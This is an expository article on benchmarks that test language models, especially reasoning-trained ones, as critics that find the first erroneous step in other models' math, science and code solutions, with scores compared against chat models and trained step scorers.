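# Reasoning-trained language models as critics of other models' solutions

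## The task, the three kinds of critic and how they are scored

In research on large language models, a critic is a model that reads a problem and someone else's solution, usually another language model's, and judges whether the solution is sound and, if not, where it first goes wrong. Some of the research concerns code and science, but most concerns mathematics, where a solution is a series of written steps and one bad step can invalidate everything after it.

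Interest in critics comes largely from a shortage of human checkers. A computer can check a short final answer against a key, but not a proof, and *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that human experts cannot audit every attempt a model makes during training. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also treats automated error-finding as groundwork for a longer-term goal, "scalable oversight", meaning the supervision of AI systems whose work people find hard to judge. A critic for that purpose has to read the working as well as the result, since a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step.

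Until the autumn of 2024, a critic was either an ordinary chat model prompted to do the job or a special-purpose model trained to grade the steps of a solution. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering then appeared, and researchers began to try them as critics too.

### The first-error task

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions with expert labels. The critic's only task is to name the earliest wrong step in a solution or state that there is none.

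One of its items asks for the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, wrote the solution. Counting from 0, its steps run like this:

- Step 0 recalls that cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1 subtracts 360° from 568° and gets cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2 looks for an angle in the required range. It applies the identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and gets cos 208° = cos(−28°).
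- Step 3 uses the fact that cos(−θ) = cos θ and gets cos 28°.

Steps 0 and 1 are right. Step 2 is wrong because it drops a minus sign from the identity cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. In fact, cos 208° is about −0.88, while cos 28° is about +0.88. The solution should have used cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives n = 152. This item's label is therefore 2, and an item with no error is labeled −1. For a solution with steps s₀ to sₙ₋₁, where n is now the number of steps, the critic must return one whole number from −1 to n − 1.

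Step 3 shows why the task stops at the first error. Its trigonometry is valid on its own, but it operates on an expression that should never have appeared, so whether to call the step right or wrong is a matter of convention. Zheng and colleagues avoid the question by asking only for the earliest mistake. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) had already stopped its labels at the same point, partly because, when there is no easy final answer to check, finding a solution's first mistake takes a human labeller about as much work as deciding whether the solution is correct.

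### What each critic takes in and puts out

A step scorer, which the literature calls a process reward model or PRM, is a language model that researchers have retrained to grade. The one that Lightman and colleagues built processes the whole solution in a single forward pass, the sweep of computation that a model ordinarily performs to predict a next word. At the end of each step it gives a probability that the step is correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, went further into the machinery. They removed the part of the network that predicts words and put in its place two small layers that output one number. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the score of step t as

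r_t = σ(f(x, s_{1:t})),

where x is the problem, s_{1:t} are the steps up to and including step t, f is the trained network and σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. The formula also shows a limitation. The score of a step depends on that step and what came before it, so a later absurdity cannot send the scorer back to revise an earlier grade.

A threshold turns scores into a verdict. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5. The first step below it counts as the error, and a solution with no step below it passes. Suppose a scorer gave the four cosine steps, numbered from 0, scores of 0.97, 0.94, 0.21 and 0.40. Its verdict would be 2, which is correct, and the low score on step 3 would not affect it. A higher threshold makes a scorer stricter. For two of the scorers they tested, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked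 best on the easiest problems and used it for the rest. Choosing a separate threshold for each difficulty level improved the results only slightly, so poorly chosen thresholds explain little of those scorers' error.

A hybrid, the generative step scorer, writes a short check of the step before grading it. Its score often comes from how much more probability the model assigns to the word "yes" than to "no".

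A chat model can be prompted to act as a critic without retraining. The ProcessBench prompt contains the problem, the solution split into paragraphs, and an instruction to return the index of the paragraph where the earliest error occurs. The model comments on the paragraphs and then gives the index. Unlike a step scorer, it sees the whole solution before making any judgment, and it writes an explanation that a person can check.

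A reasoning-trained model gets the same prompt and returns the same kind of number, but it is trained differently and produces a long stretch of private working before its verdict. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded their first model, R1-Zero, for reaching correct final answers in a set format, with no constraint on how it got there. During training, its answers grew longer and began to include checks, reconsidered steps and alternative approaches. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the o1 models, describes a similar effect, in which the model learns to recognise and correct its own mistakes. OpenAI shows users a summary of the working and hides the raw text.

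That reward does not depend on judging other models' solutions, so experiments were needed to find out whether a model's habit of checking its own work would carry over to checking theirs.

Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning-trained model with open weights, illustrates such a check because anyone can read its working. Zheng and colleagues print its critique of the cosine item. It passes steps 0 and 1 in a line or two each. At step 2 it goes through several related identities without settling whether the one used is correct, then substitutes θ = 30°. The two sides come out as √3/2 and −√3/2, so the identity fails and the verdict is 2. The critique never works out n. This is local checking, which tests whether a step is correct given the steps before it. A critic could also have re-solved the problem, found 152, and looked for where the solution departed from its own.

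### The making of ProcessBench

The problems in ProcessBench come from the test sets of four public collections, which range from grade-school word problems to olympiad questions. Twelve open chat models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions.

Zheng and colleagues had to define a step before anyone could label one. Solutions are usually split at blank lines, but some of the twelve models left a blank line after every formula and others left hardly any. So the team removed all the line breaks and had a single model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, insert new ones between logical steps. It altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the team dropped those whose final answer had changed. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning Jury* that splitting at blank lines can also break up a piece of code or a derivation.

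The team then drew equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, 200 of each for the easiest collection and 500 of each for the other three. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, who had all passed a qualifying test, looked for the first error. They hesitated over olympiad problems they were unsure how to solve, so the team gave them reference solutions, which the critics do not receive.

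Three experts first labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three agreed. If no three of the five labels matched, the team discarded the solution, which happened to about 30% of solutions over the whole process.

| Source | Level | Flawed solutions | Sound solutions | Average steps (flawed) | First three experts agreed (flawed / sound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
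| GSM8K | Grade school | 207 | 193 | 5.3 | 66.7% / 95.9% |
| MATH | Competition | 594 | 406 | 6.8 | 59.4% / 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 661 | 339 | 8.9 | 52.8% / 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 759 | 241 | 8.6 | 47.8% / 80.1% |

The last column covers only the solutions that were kept, and even among these the first three experts named the same step in fewer than half of the flawed Omni-MATH cases. Zheng and colleagues concede that some labels may be wrong and that the discarded solutions may have been especially hard. ProcessBench therefore tests critics on errors that experts can agree on.

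Other sets of labels have the same problem, sometimes worse. In a pilot study for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators independently marked 18 physics solutions by frontier models. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. Agreement rose to 64% when choices one step apart counted as a match. The biggest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and then abandons it.

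Papers differ on what counts as an error. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution. Pandit and colleagues give no credit for a step that uses a result without properly supporting it. Yeadon and colleagues do not mark a plausible claim as false just because its proof is missing. A strict critic could therefore score well under one of these rules and appear to flag too many errors under another.

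### Balanced F1

Two rates describe a critic's results on the first-error task. Error recall, a, is the share of flawed solutions on which the critic names exactly the right step. Acceptance rate, b, is the share of sound solutions that it passes. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean:

balanced F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

On the Omni-MATH problems, o1-mini, a small reasoning-trained model that OpenAI released in 2024, had an error recall of 74.8% and an acceptance rate of 91.7%. Its balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the two rates, is 2 × 74.8 × 91.7 / (74.8 + 91.7) = 82.4. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a chat model from the same year, accepted almost as many sound solutions (90.9%) but found the error in only 36.6% of the flawed ones, so its balanced F1 is 2 × 36.6 × 90.9 / (36.6 + 90.9) = 52.2. The score for o1-mini is close to the plain average of its two rates, 83.3. The Qwen model's score is well below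 its plain average of 63.8 because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower rate.

A critic that passes every solution has b = 100% and a = 0, so the numerator is zero and so is the score. Its plain accuracy on the GSM8K items would still be 48%, because 193 of the 400 solutions are sound. A critic that rejects every solution also scores zero, since then b = 0.

Zheng and colleagues call balanced F1 "F1", which invites confusion with the ordinary F1 score. Ordinary F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are justified, and precision changes with the mix of flawed and sound items in the test. Balanced F1 does not depend on that mix, because each of its two rates is computed on one class only. Pandit and colleagues introduced the longer name to avoid this confusion. They also write TNR for error recall and TPR for acceptance rate, because they treat a sound solution as the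 "positive" case.

Critics with similar overall scores can make different mistakes. On Omni-MATH, the chat model GPT-4o scored 53.5 and the Qwen model scored 52.2. GPT-4o caught more errors, with an error recall of 45.2%, but its acceptance rate was 65.6%, so it raised false alarms on about a third of the sound solutions, compared with a tenth for Qwen. Someone filtering training data and someone grading students would probably not want the same critic. The test conditions also differed. Zheng and colleagues ran the open models eight times per item and took the majority verdict, but ran o1-mini and GPT-4o once.

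Chance level in the first-error task is also well below 50, the score Pandit and colleagues assign to a random guesser, which suits a yes-or-no judgement. A critic that flips a coin to decide whether a solution has an error, and then picks one of nine steps at random, would name the right step in about 6% of flawed solutions and have a balanced F1 of about 10.

### Labelling every step, or judging the whole

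Researchers also give critics two tasks besides finding the first error, and scores on the three are not interchangeable. In the step-level task, the critic labels every step right or wrong, which requires a rule for steps after the first error. Pandit and colleagues chose a strict rule that counts any step built on an earlier mistake as wrong, so step 3 of the cosine solution would be an error. In the whole-solution task, the critic only has to accept or reject the solution, so it can reject a flawed one for the wrong reason and still be marked correct.

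*Hard2Verify* compares the three on 200 solutions by frontier models to recent olympiad-style problems, with 1,860 labelled steps. On the same solutions, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored a balanced F1 of 89.5 for judging whole solutions, 85.8 for single steps and 69.7 for the first error. The wording of the request also affects the score. When GPT-5 labelled every step and Pandit and colleagues took the first one it had marked wrong, its first-error score rose to 75.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points from the same change, while ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B lost nearly twelve.

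There is a case against using the first-error task for long proofs. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AdvancedMathBench* that a model's proof often contains a minor slip, such as a muddled symbol, well before the fatal error. A label that marks only the first error then misses the fatal one. Their experts read each of 888 proofs to the end and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones. Critics had to accept or reject each proof and explain why, and another model compared the explanation with the experts' analysis. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting reached a balanced F1 of 76.0 when only the verdict counted, and 64.9 when its reasons and the location of the error also had to be right. The objection is weaker for the short solutions in ProcessBench, and the first-error task at least requires critics to locate the error, which makes a lucky rejection much less likely.

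### Chat models as critics before late 2024

In 2023, the prevailing view was that language models were poor judges of reasoning, including their own. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and revise their answers without any indication of whether those answers were right. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. They concluded that models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning". Some earlier studies that reported gains from self-correction had used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising.

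Reviewing one's own answer differs from reviewing someone else's, and a model asked to recheck its answer without being given a reason may simply change it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning by Google's PaLM 2 on simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of shuffled objects, and asked five chat models to find the first mistake in each. People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes in such tasks were, but the best model, GPT-4, got 52.9% right.

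When GPT-4 reasoned through each step before judging it, its overall accuracy dropped to 43.4%. Across the models, more elaborate checking came with more false alarms on correct reasoning, and Tyen and colleagues suspected that each extra call gave the model another chance to find fault. Yet when they told a model where the mistake was and let it try again from there, results improved on all five kinds of task, so they concluded that poor self-correction came from a failure to find mistakes. A small classifier that they trained on other tasks found mistakes better than a large prompted model did, which suggested that purpose-built scorers were more promising.

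## Reasoning-trained critics compared with chat models

ProcessBench, released in December 2024, included the first large comparison of the two kinds of model. Zheng and colleagues tested 17 chat models and two reasoning-trained models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B-Preview, on the first-error task. Averaged over the four collections of problems, o1-mini had a balanced F1 of 87.9 and QwQ had 71.5. The best chat models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 61.9 and 61.2. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model the same size as QwQ, scored 49.3. All five models are now well behind the frontier, but most of the questions studied in later experiments came from these results.

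### Where the gain lay

The two halves of the score differ greatly, which the averages do not show. Each pair in this table gives error recall, then acceptance rate, in percent.

| Critic | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 88.9 / 97.9 | 83.5 / 95.1 | 80.2 / 95.6 | 74.8 / 91.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning) | 81.6 / 95.3 | 78.1 / 79.3 | 61.4 / 54.6 | 55.7 / 68.0 |
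| GPT-4o (chat) | 70.0 / 91.2 | 54.4 / 76.6 | 45.8 / 58.4 | 45.2 / 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (chat) | 62.8 / 96.9 | 46.3 / 93.1 | 38.7 / 92.6 | 36.6 / 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (chat) | 49.3 / 97.9 | 36.7 / 95.8 | 25.3 / 95.9 | 24.1 / 92.5 |

Nearly all of o1-mini's lead over Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is in error recall, which was 26 points higher on the grade-school problems and 37 to 42 points higher on the three harder sets. Its acceptance rate for error-free solutions was at most three points higher, because the chat model already accepted more than 90% of them. As the problems got harder, the chat model kept accepting error-free solutions but found a smaller share of the errors.

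Some chat models did not have high acceptance rates. GPT-4o was one, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct accepted only 1.5% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions.

QwQ improved in a different way from o1-mini. It found 31 to 42 percentage points more of the errors than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but on OlympiadBench it passed only 54.6% of the sound solutions, against 95.9% for the chat model. QwQ still has the higher balanced F1 there, 57.8 against 40.0, but its false alarms would be a problem for some users. For 900 sound olympiad solutions, those rates imply about 409 false alarms from QwQ and 37 from the chat model.

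### Eight votes or one run

QwQ's score of 71.5 comes from a vote over eight runs. Zheng and colleagues also ran the open models once each with greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next word. QwQ's four scores were then 70.9, 56.3, 34.6 and 34.6, an average of about 49, compared with about 58 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and about 45 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The reasoning-trained model therefore scored below the larger chat model and only four points above the one of its own size. Voting raised QwQ's average by about 22 points and each chat model's by only three or four.

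The comparison changes the decoding method as well as the number of runs, though, because the single run is greedy and the eight are sampled. QwQ's error recall and acceptance rate both fell, to 37.8% and 31.9% on OlympiadBench, whereas a critic that only becomes stricter loses on one rate and usually gains on the other. Runs that end without a usable verdict would lower both rates, because a missing verdict counts as wrong whether the solution is flawed or sound. This explanation is plausible because models that reason at length are prone to repeating themselves under greedy decoding, but the published scores cannot confirm it.

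The comparison between o1-mini and GPT-4o does not have this problem, because both models had one run per item and no vote. o1-mini beat GPT-4o by 26 points. However, OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either model or what they have in common, so the gap cannot be attributed to reasoning training alone.

### The same network with and without reasoning

Critics' scores can differ widely for reasons unrelated to reasoning training. Among the general Qwen2.5 chat models, average scores ran from 32.6 at 7 billion parameters to 61.2 at 72 billion. At 32 billion, the version specialised for code scored 56.1, seven points above the general one. The version specialised for mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, averaged only 45.5 and located about 19% of the errors in olympiad-level solutions, half as many as the general model of its size. A fair test of reasoning training therefore has to keep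 as much else as possible the same.

DeepSeek's models allow one such test. DeepSeek-V3-0324, a chat model, and DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning-trained one, come from the same base model. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, gave both the same prompt and took the majority verdict of eight runs. They report ordinary F1, computed for sound solutions, which is not directly comparable with balanced F1, but the two underlying rates can be worked out from their figures. Over the whole of ProcessBench, V3 located about 61% of the errors and R1 about 78%, while both passed about 93% of the sound solutions, so the whole gain was in error recall.

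A second comparison holds size fixed as well, but its results come from two papers. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on R1's written reasoning, so the model learned to reason at length by imitation instead of through its own reinforcement learning. In tests by Wu and colleagues, it located about 64% of the errors on ProcessBench and accepted about 97% of the error-free solutions. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the chat model from the same base, scored about 30% and 95% in the original ProcessBench tests, also with eight votes. Some of the difference may come from the prompt, because Wu and colleagues used a much longer one with instructions to repeat each step before checking it and to try counterexamples when a step looks doubtful.

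Many recent models let users turn private reasoning on or off, so the two modes can be compared without differences in size or base model. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran seven such models both ways on ProcessBench and on their own benchmark, LSR-Ben, which applies the first-error task to 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. The table gives balanced F1 without voting, averaged over three runs for the open models and from a single run for GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

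| Critic | ProcessBench, thinking off | ProcessBench, thinking on | LSR-Ben, thinking off | LSR-Ben, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.1 | 73.6 | 29.3 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.3 | 75.7 | 34.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.4 | 76.0 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 | 76.5 | 36.7 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 | 55.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 80.1 | 50.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 84.4 | 63.8 | 64.4 |

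Thinking raised the 2025 Qwen3 models' ProcessBench scores by 11 to 20 points. With thinking on, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 73.6, higher than the 32-billion-parameter model's 65.9 with thinking off. Qwen3-32B also scored higher in single runs than QwQ had with eight votes, so the need for voting seems to have been a weakness of that one early preview model.

Among the newest models, however, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gained only about one point each from thinking, while GPT-5.5 gained seven. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also had the highest scores with thinking off, far above any chat model's score in 2024. Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a 2025 chat model without a thinking mode, scored 75.2 on ProcessBench, higher than QwQ with voting.

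The gains may be small partly because ProcessBench leaves little room for improvement. Wu and colleagues consider it close to saturated because the models that wrote its solutions made fairly elementary mistakes. When they asked only whether a solution contained an error anywhere, most of the reasoning critics they tested scored above 90. Saturation cannot be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gained just as little on LSR-Ben, where they had far more room to improve.

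Turning thinking off removes the reasoning text when the model judges a solution, but it does not undo the model's training. A model trained with reinforcement learning may check steps more carefully even when it answers at once, and it can still write a short explanation before its verdict. The on-and-off tests therefore measure what long reasoning adds to a model that already has this training. They probably understate the difference between a 2026 reasoning model and a chat model without that training.

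Models can differ considerably as critics when thinking is off. In that mode, GPT-5.5 named a step before the true first error in 41.7% of LSR-Ben's flawed solutions, compared with 22% to 26% for Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. This tendency to flag errors too early largely explains why it scored below DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking.

The same pattern appears in a model trained specifically to verify solutions. *Solve-Detect-Verify* (2025) introduced FlexiVe, which has a thinking mode and a quick mode. On ProcessBench, the thinking mode generally scored higher for the same number of samples, but the quick mode used about 77.5% fewer tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A user could run roughly four quick checks with the tokens needed for one long check.

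### Olympiad proofs by frontier models

The solutions that critics review in ProcessBench come from models that were modest even in 2024. Pandit and colleagues released Hard2Verify in October 2025 to test critics on solutions from stronger models, and published it at ACL in July 2026.

Its 80 problems come from ten competitions and problem lists that became public in 2024 or 2025, and almost half are from the shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one step-by-step solution per problem, without web search or code. Pandit and colleagues removed garbled solutions and those with only a few overlong steps, which left 200. Most of these (78.5%) answer open-ended questions, such as requests for a proof, so a critic cannot check them by comparing a final answer with a memorized one.

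The team hired 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. One annotator graded each solution step by step against the official solution, which took 90 minutes on average. Three rounds of review followed. Annotators could consult the internet, mathematical software and language models. Under the benchmark's strict rule, they judged 1,080 steps correct and 780 incorrect. The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were correct at every step.

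Pandit and colleagues ran reasoning models at their highest effort setting. They ran each chat model once with greedy decoding. GPT-5 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models scored lower on step labels at lower effort settings. All figures in the table are percentages except balanced F1.

| Critic | Wrong steps caught | Right steps passed | Balanced F1, every step | First errors located | Sound solutions passed | Balanced F1, first error |
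|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (chat) | 14.1 | 98.2 | 24.7 | 12.0 | 92.9 | 21.3 |
| Kimi K2 (chat) | 27.6 | 96.0 | 42.8 | 19.6 | 78.6 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 36.0 | 91.9 | 51.8 | 15.8 | 88.1 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 47.6 | 90.3 | 62.3 | 32.3 | 76.2 | 45.4 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 52.3 | 97.5 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 92.9 | 57.6 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 62.3 | 95.1 | 75.3 | 46.8 | 73.8 | 57.3 |
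| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 78.7 | 94.4 | 85.8 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 69.7 |

OpenAI released GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, so release date does not explain the difference between them. GPT-4.1 accepted nearly all the correct steps, but also 86% of the incorrect ones. It located the first error in 19 of the 158 flawed solutions, compared with 66 for o4-mini, 74 for o3 and 99 for GPT-5. The step labels show the same pattern as ProcessBench, but more extreme. Every critic accepted nearly all the correct steps, while error recall differed more than fivefold.

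Older chat models almost completely failed as critics on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had averaged 58.0 on ProcessBench, close to GPT-4o, but on Hard2Verify it located the first error in only two of 158 solutions and had a balanced F1 of 2.5.

Reasoning-trained critics did not always do better than chat models. Kimi K2, a chat model far larger than the reasoning-trained Qwen3-32B, was better at locating first errors, although Qwen3-32B was better when each critic had to label every step. The acceptance rates for whole solutions are also based on few solutions. The gap between o4-mini and o3 on this measure comes from eight solutions out of 42, which is weak evidence that o3 is stricter.

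### A test on which the advantage disappeared

OPV-Bench, which Wu and colleagues built for their own critic, gives the opposite result. It contains about 2,200 solutions to problems from school to undergraduate level. Reasoning-trained models wrote the original working, and DeepSeek-V3 condensed it into a clean series of steps. DeepSeek's chat model, V3, scored 67.8 on ordinary F1 and its reasoning model, R1, scored 64.7, again with eight votes each. By the same calculation as before, V3 located about 40% of the errors and passed about 81% of the sound solutions, while R1 located about 36% and passed about 78%. The open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, at high effort, scored slightly below R1.

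Wu and colleagues suggest that training that rewarded only final answers may have left these models with a weakness. Another possible explanation is how they built the benchmark. To reduce expert labour, they sent experts mainly the solutions on which their own critic gave inconsistent verdicts across runs. That critic was built from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained on R1's reasoning, so the pool of labelled solutions from which they took the benchmark was weighted towards cases that confuse R1-like critics.

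The labelling rule may also have lowered the scores of strict critics. Annotators accepted steps that were "flawed but tolerable", meaning two or three sentences could repair them. The critics' prompt does not mention this allowance, and tells them to look for subtle errors and reject any guess without proof. A critic that followed those instructions closely would lose points on sound solutions and would often stop at too early a step in flawed ones.

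On Hard2Verify, where critics are given the benchmark's strict rule, the same gpt-oss-120b scored 60.6 on first errors, nearly three times GPT-4.1's score. So difficult proofs do not in themselves cancel the advantage of reasoning critics. OPV-Bench does show that the size of the advantage, and even its direction, depends on which errors a benchmark contains and how severely its labels treat them.

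### Science and logic

LSR-Ben tests whether critics can locate errors outside mathematics. Sun and colleagues took science problems from MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, and logic problems from five other datasets. Fifteen models wrote the solutions, which average almost 14 steps. Three annotators with bachelor's degrees looked for the first error in each solution and classified it. When they disagreed, they read one another's reasons and could change their minds over two rounds.

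All seven models did much worse on this material than on ProcessBench, with or without thinking. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best score with thinking on, 64.4. Part of the drop may come from the longer solutions, which have more wrong steps to choose from.

Thinking raised the scores of the four Qwen3 models by an average of about 13 points in physics and in chemistry but only about 3 in biology. The types of error in the solutions may explain the difference. In chemistry, 46.5% of the errors were miscalculations, which a critic can catch by redoing the calculation. In biology, 43.5% came from false background knowledge, and reasoning longer will seldom supply a fact that the model has not learned. GPT-5.5 does not fit this explanation neatly, since thinking added 11 points to its biology score and 8 to its chemistry score. It may have learned more biology than the Qwen3 models, which would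 give it more facts to recall while thinking.

Thinking made some critics worse on some logic problems. In abductive reasoning, which means inferring the most likely cause of some facts, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 19.0 to 5.8 and Qwen3-14B's from 24.7 to 16.4, although Qwen3-32B's rose from 22.0 to 32.9. Sun and colleagues single out reasoning by analogy and blame overthinking, arguing that such problems need only a surface comparison of meanings. Their figures support this weakly, because thinking lowered analogy scores for three models and raised them for the other four.

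### Medicine, law and code

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of subjects, including medical exam questions, graduate-level science, Python programs, US law and Lojban, a constructed language with a strict grammar. Critics first had to say whether a piece of reasoning was correct or flawed. If it was flawed, they also had to identify the flaw, and a Claude model judged whether their explanation matched an expert's.

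The table compares two chat models with o3-mini, a small reasoning-trained model run at medium effort. It gives the percentage of flawed items in which each critic found the same flaw as the expert. In surgery, Lojban and law, the critics judged single sentences.

| Material | GPT-4o (chat) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (chat) | o3-mini (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 30.2 | 36.2 | 66.2 |
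| Graduate-level science | 41.0 | 53.4 | 61.8 |
| University mathematics and applied problems | 52.2 | 57.9 | 74.7 |
| Arguments about Python programs | 44.7 | 53.6 | 59.9 |
| Surgery | 74.7 | 77.3 | 81.9 |
| Lojban | 52.5 | 55.3 | 71.5 |
| Law | 53.6 | 80.1 | 45.9 |

o3-mini led everywhere except in law. The graduate-level science items show why it is worth asking for the flaw as well as the verdict. On the verdict alone, GPT-4o and o3-mini had almost the same ordinary F1, 69.1 and 69.5. o3-mini rejected 95.8% of the flawed solutions, against 74.9% for GPT-4o, and was much more often right about the reason. But it also passed only 55.5% of the sound solutions, fewer than GPT-4o's 65.9%. Here, as with QwQ on olympiad problems, better error-finding came with more false alarms.

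The choice of items probably makes GPT-4o look worse than it is. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the medical answers, and Recchia and colleagues chose the questions so that 80% of those answers were wrong. For the code items, they had GPT-4 insert bugs into working programs and kept the versions whose bugs GPT-4 then failed to notice. GPT-4o, a later model from the same developer, may miss some of the same errors.

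A chat model can fail as a critic by missing errors or by reporting errors that don't exist. When asked whether a program solved its problem, GPT-4o rejected 57.9% of the buggy programs and passed 82.5% of the working ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model from a different developer, rejected 89.9% of the buggy programs but passed only 60.4% of the working ones. The reasoning model o3-mini rejected 97.8% of the buggy programs and passed 96.5% of the working ones. Its advantage over Claude in code was mostly in passing working programs, the reverse of what ProcessBench had shown for mathematics.

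The exception in law is based on 40 arguments about ten questions. The uncertainty is too large to rank o3-mini against GPT-4o, but o3-mini clearly did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a later version of the study, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) added o3, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. The larger o3 was among the best models in law, alongside the Claude models, which suggests that o3-mini did poorly because it lacked legal knowledge, not because of its reasoning training. o3 also led in medicine, graduate-level science and code, and identified the expert's flaw in 80.4% of the faulty medical answers.

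Code items in which an argument reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons remained hard for everyone. GPT-4o identified the fault in 9.1% of them, o3-mini in 23.6%, and the best model in the later version in 40.1%. Human programmers matched one another's explanations only 26.4% of the time, so part of the difficulty lies in agreeing on what the fault is. Recchia and colleagues also read through the failures and found that both models and people tended to overlook subtle errors in arguments with correct conclusions.

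## Reasoning-trained critics compared with trained step scorers

Step scorers also do poorly on solutions that reach the right conclusion through a bad step, in large part because of their training labels. In the ProcessBench results of December 2024, the open scorer Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B had an average balanced F1 of 31.5, about half the score of the best chat models and far below o1-mini's 87.9. A scorer of similar size trained on human labels reached 56.5. A month later, a 72-billion-parameter scorer trained on cleaner automatic labels reached 78.3, ahead of the reasoning-trained QwQ-32B-Preview. The same 72-billion-parameter scorer got 37.3 on the olympiad proofs in Hard2Verify.

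### Labels from people

To train a step scorer, researchers need solutions with a label on each step, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss

L = −Σ_t [y_t log r_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t)],

where y_t is the label of step t and r_t is the score the network gives it. With natural logarithms, a step labelled correct adds 0.11 to the loss if its score is 0.9 and 2.30 if its score is 0.1. The loss therefore penalises confident mistakes most. It does the same when the label is the mistake, which pushes the network towards the wrong answer.

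The largest early set of human labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023. People marked the steps of GPT-4's solutions to competition problems from MATH as good, neutral or bad. To pass a screening test, labellers had to match the team's own labels at least 75% of the time. The team collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. About 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained after excluding quality checks and steps that labellers could not judge. Most of the solutions were wrong, though many of their steps were right.

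### Labels from continuations

Few groups can pay for that much expert labour. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with an answer key and a second language model, the "completer". The completer receives the problem and the solution up to step t, and writes N different endings. If m of them reach the right answer, the step can get either of two labels:

- soft label: y_t = m / N
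- hard label: y_t = 1 if m is at least 1, and 0 if m is 0.

The team labelled about 440,000 solutions without human help, using eight endings per step. Each label measures the completer's chance of finishing with the right answer, not whether the step is correct.

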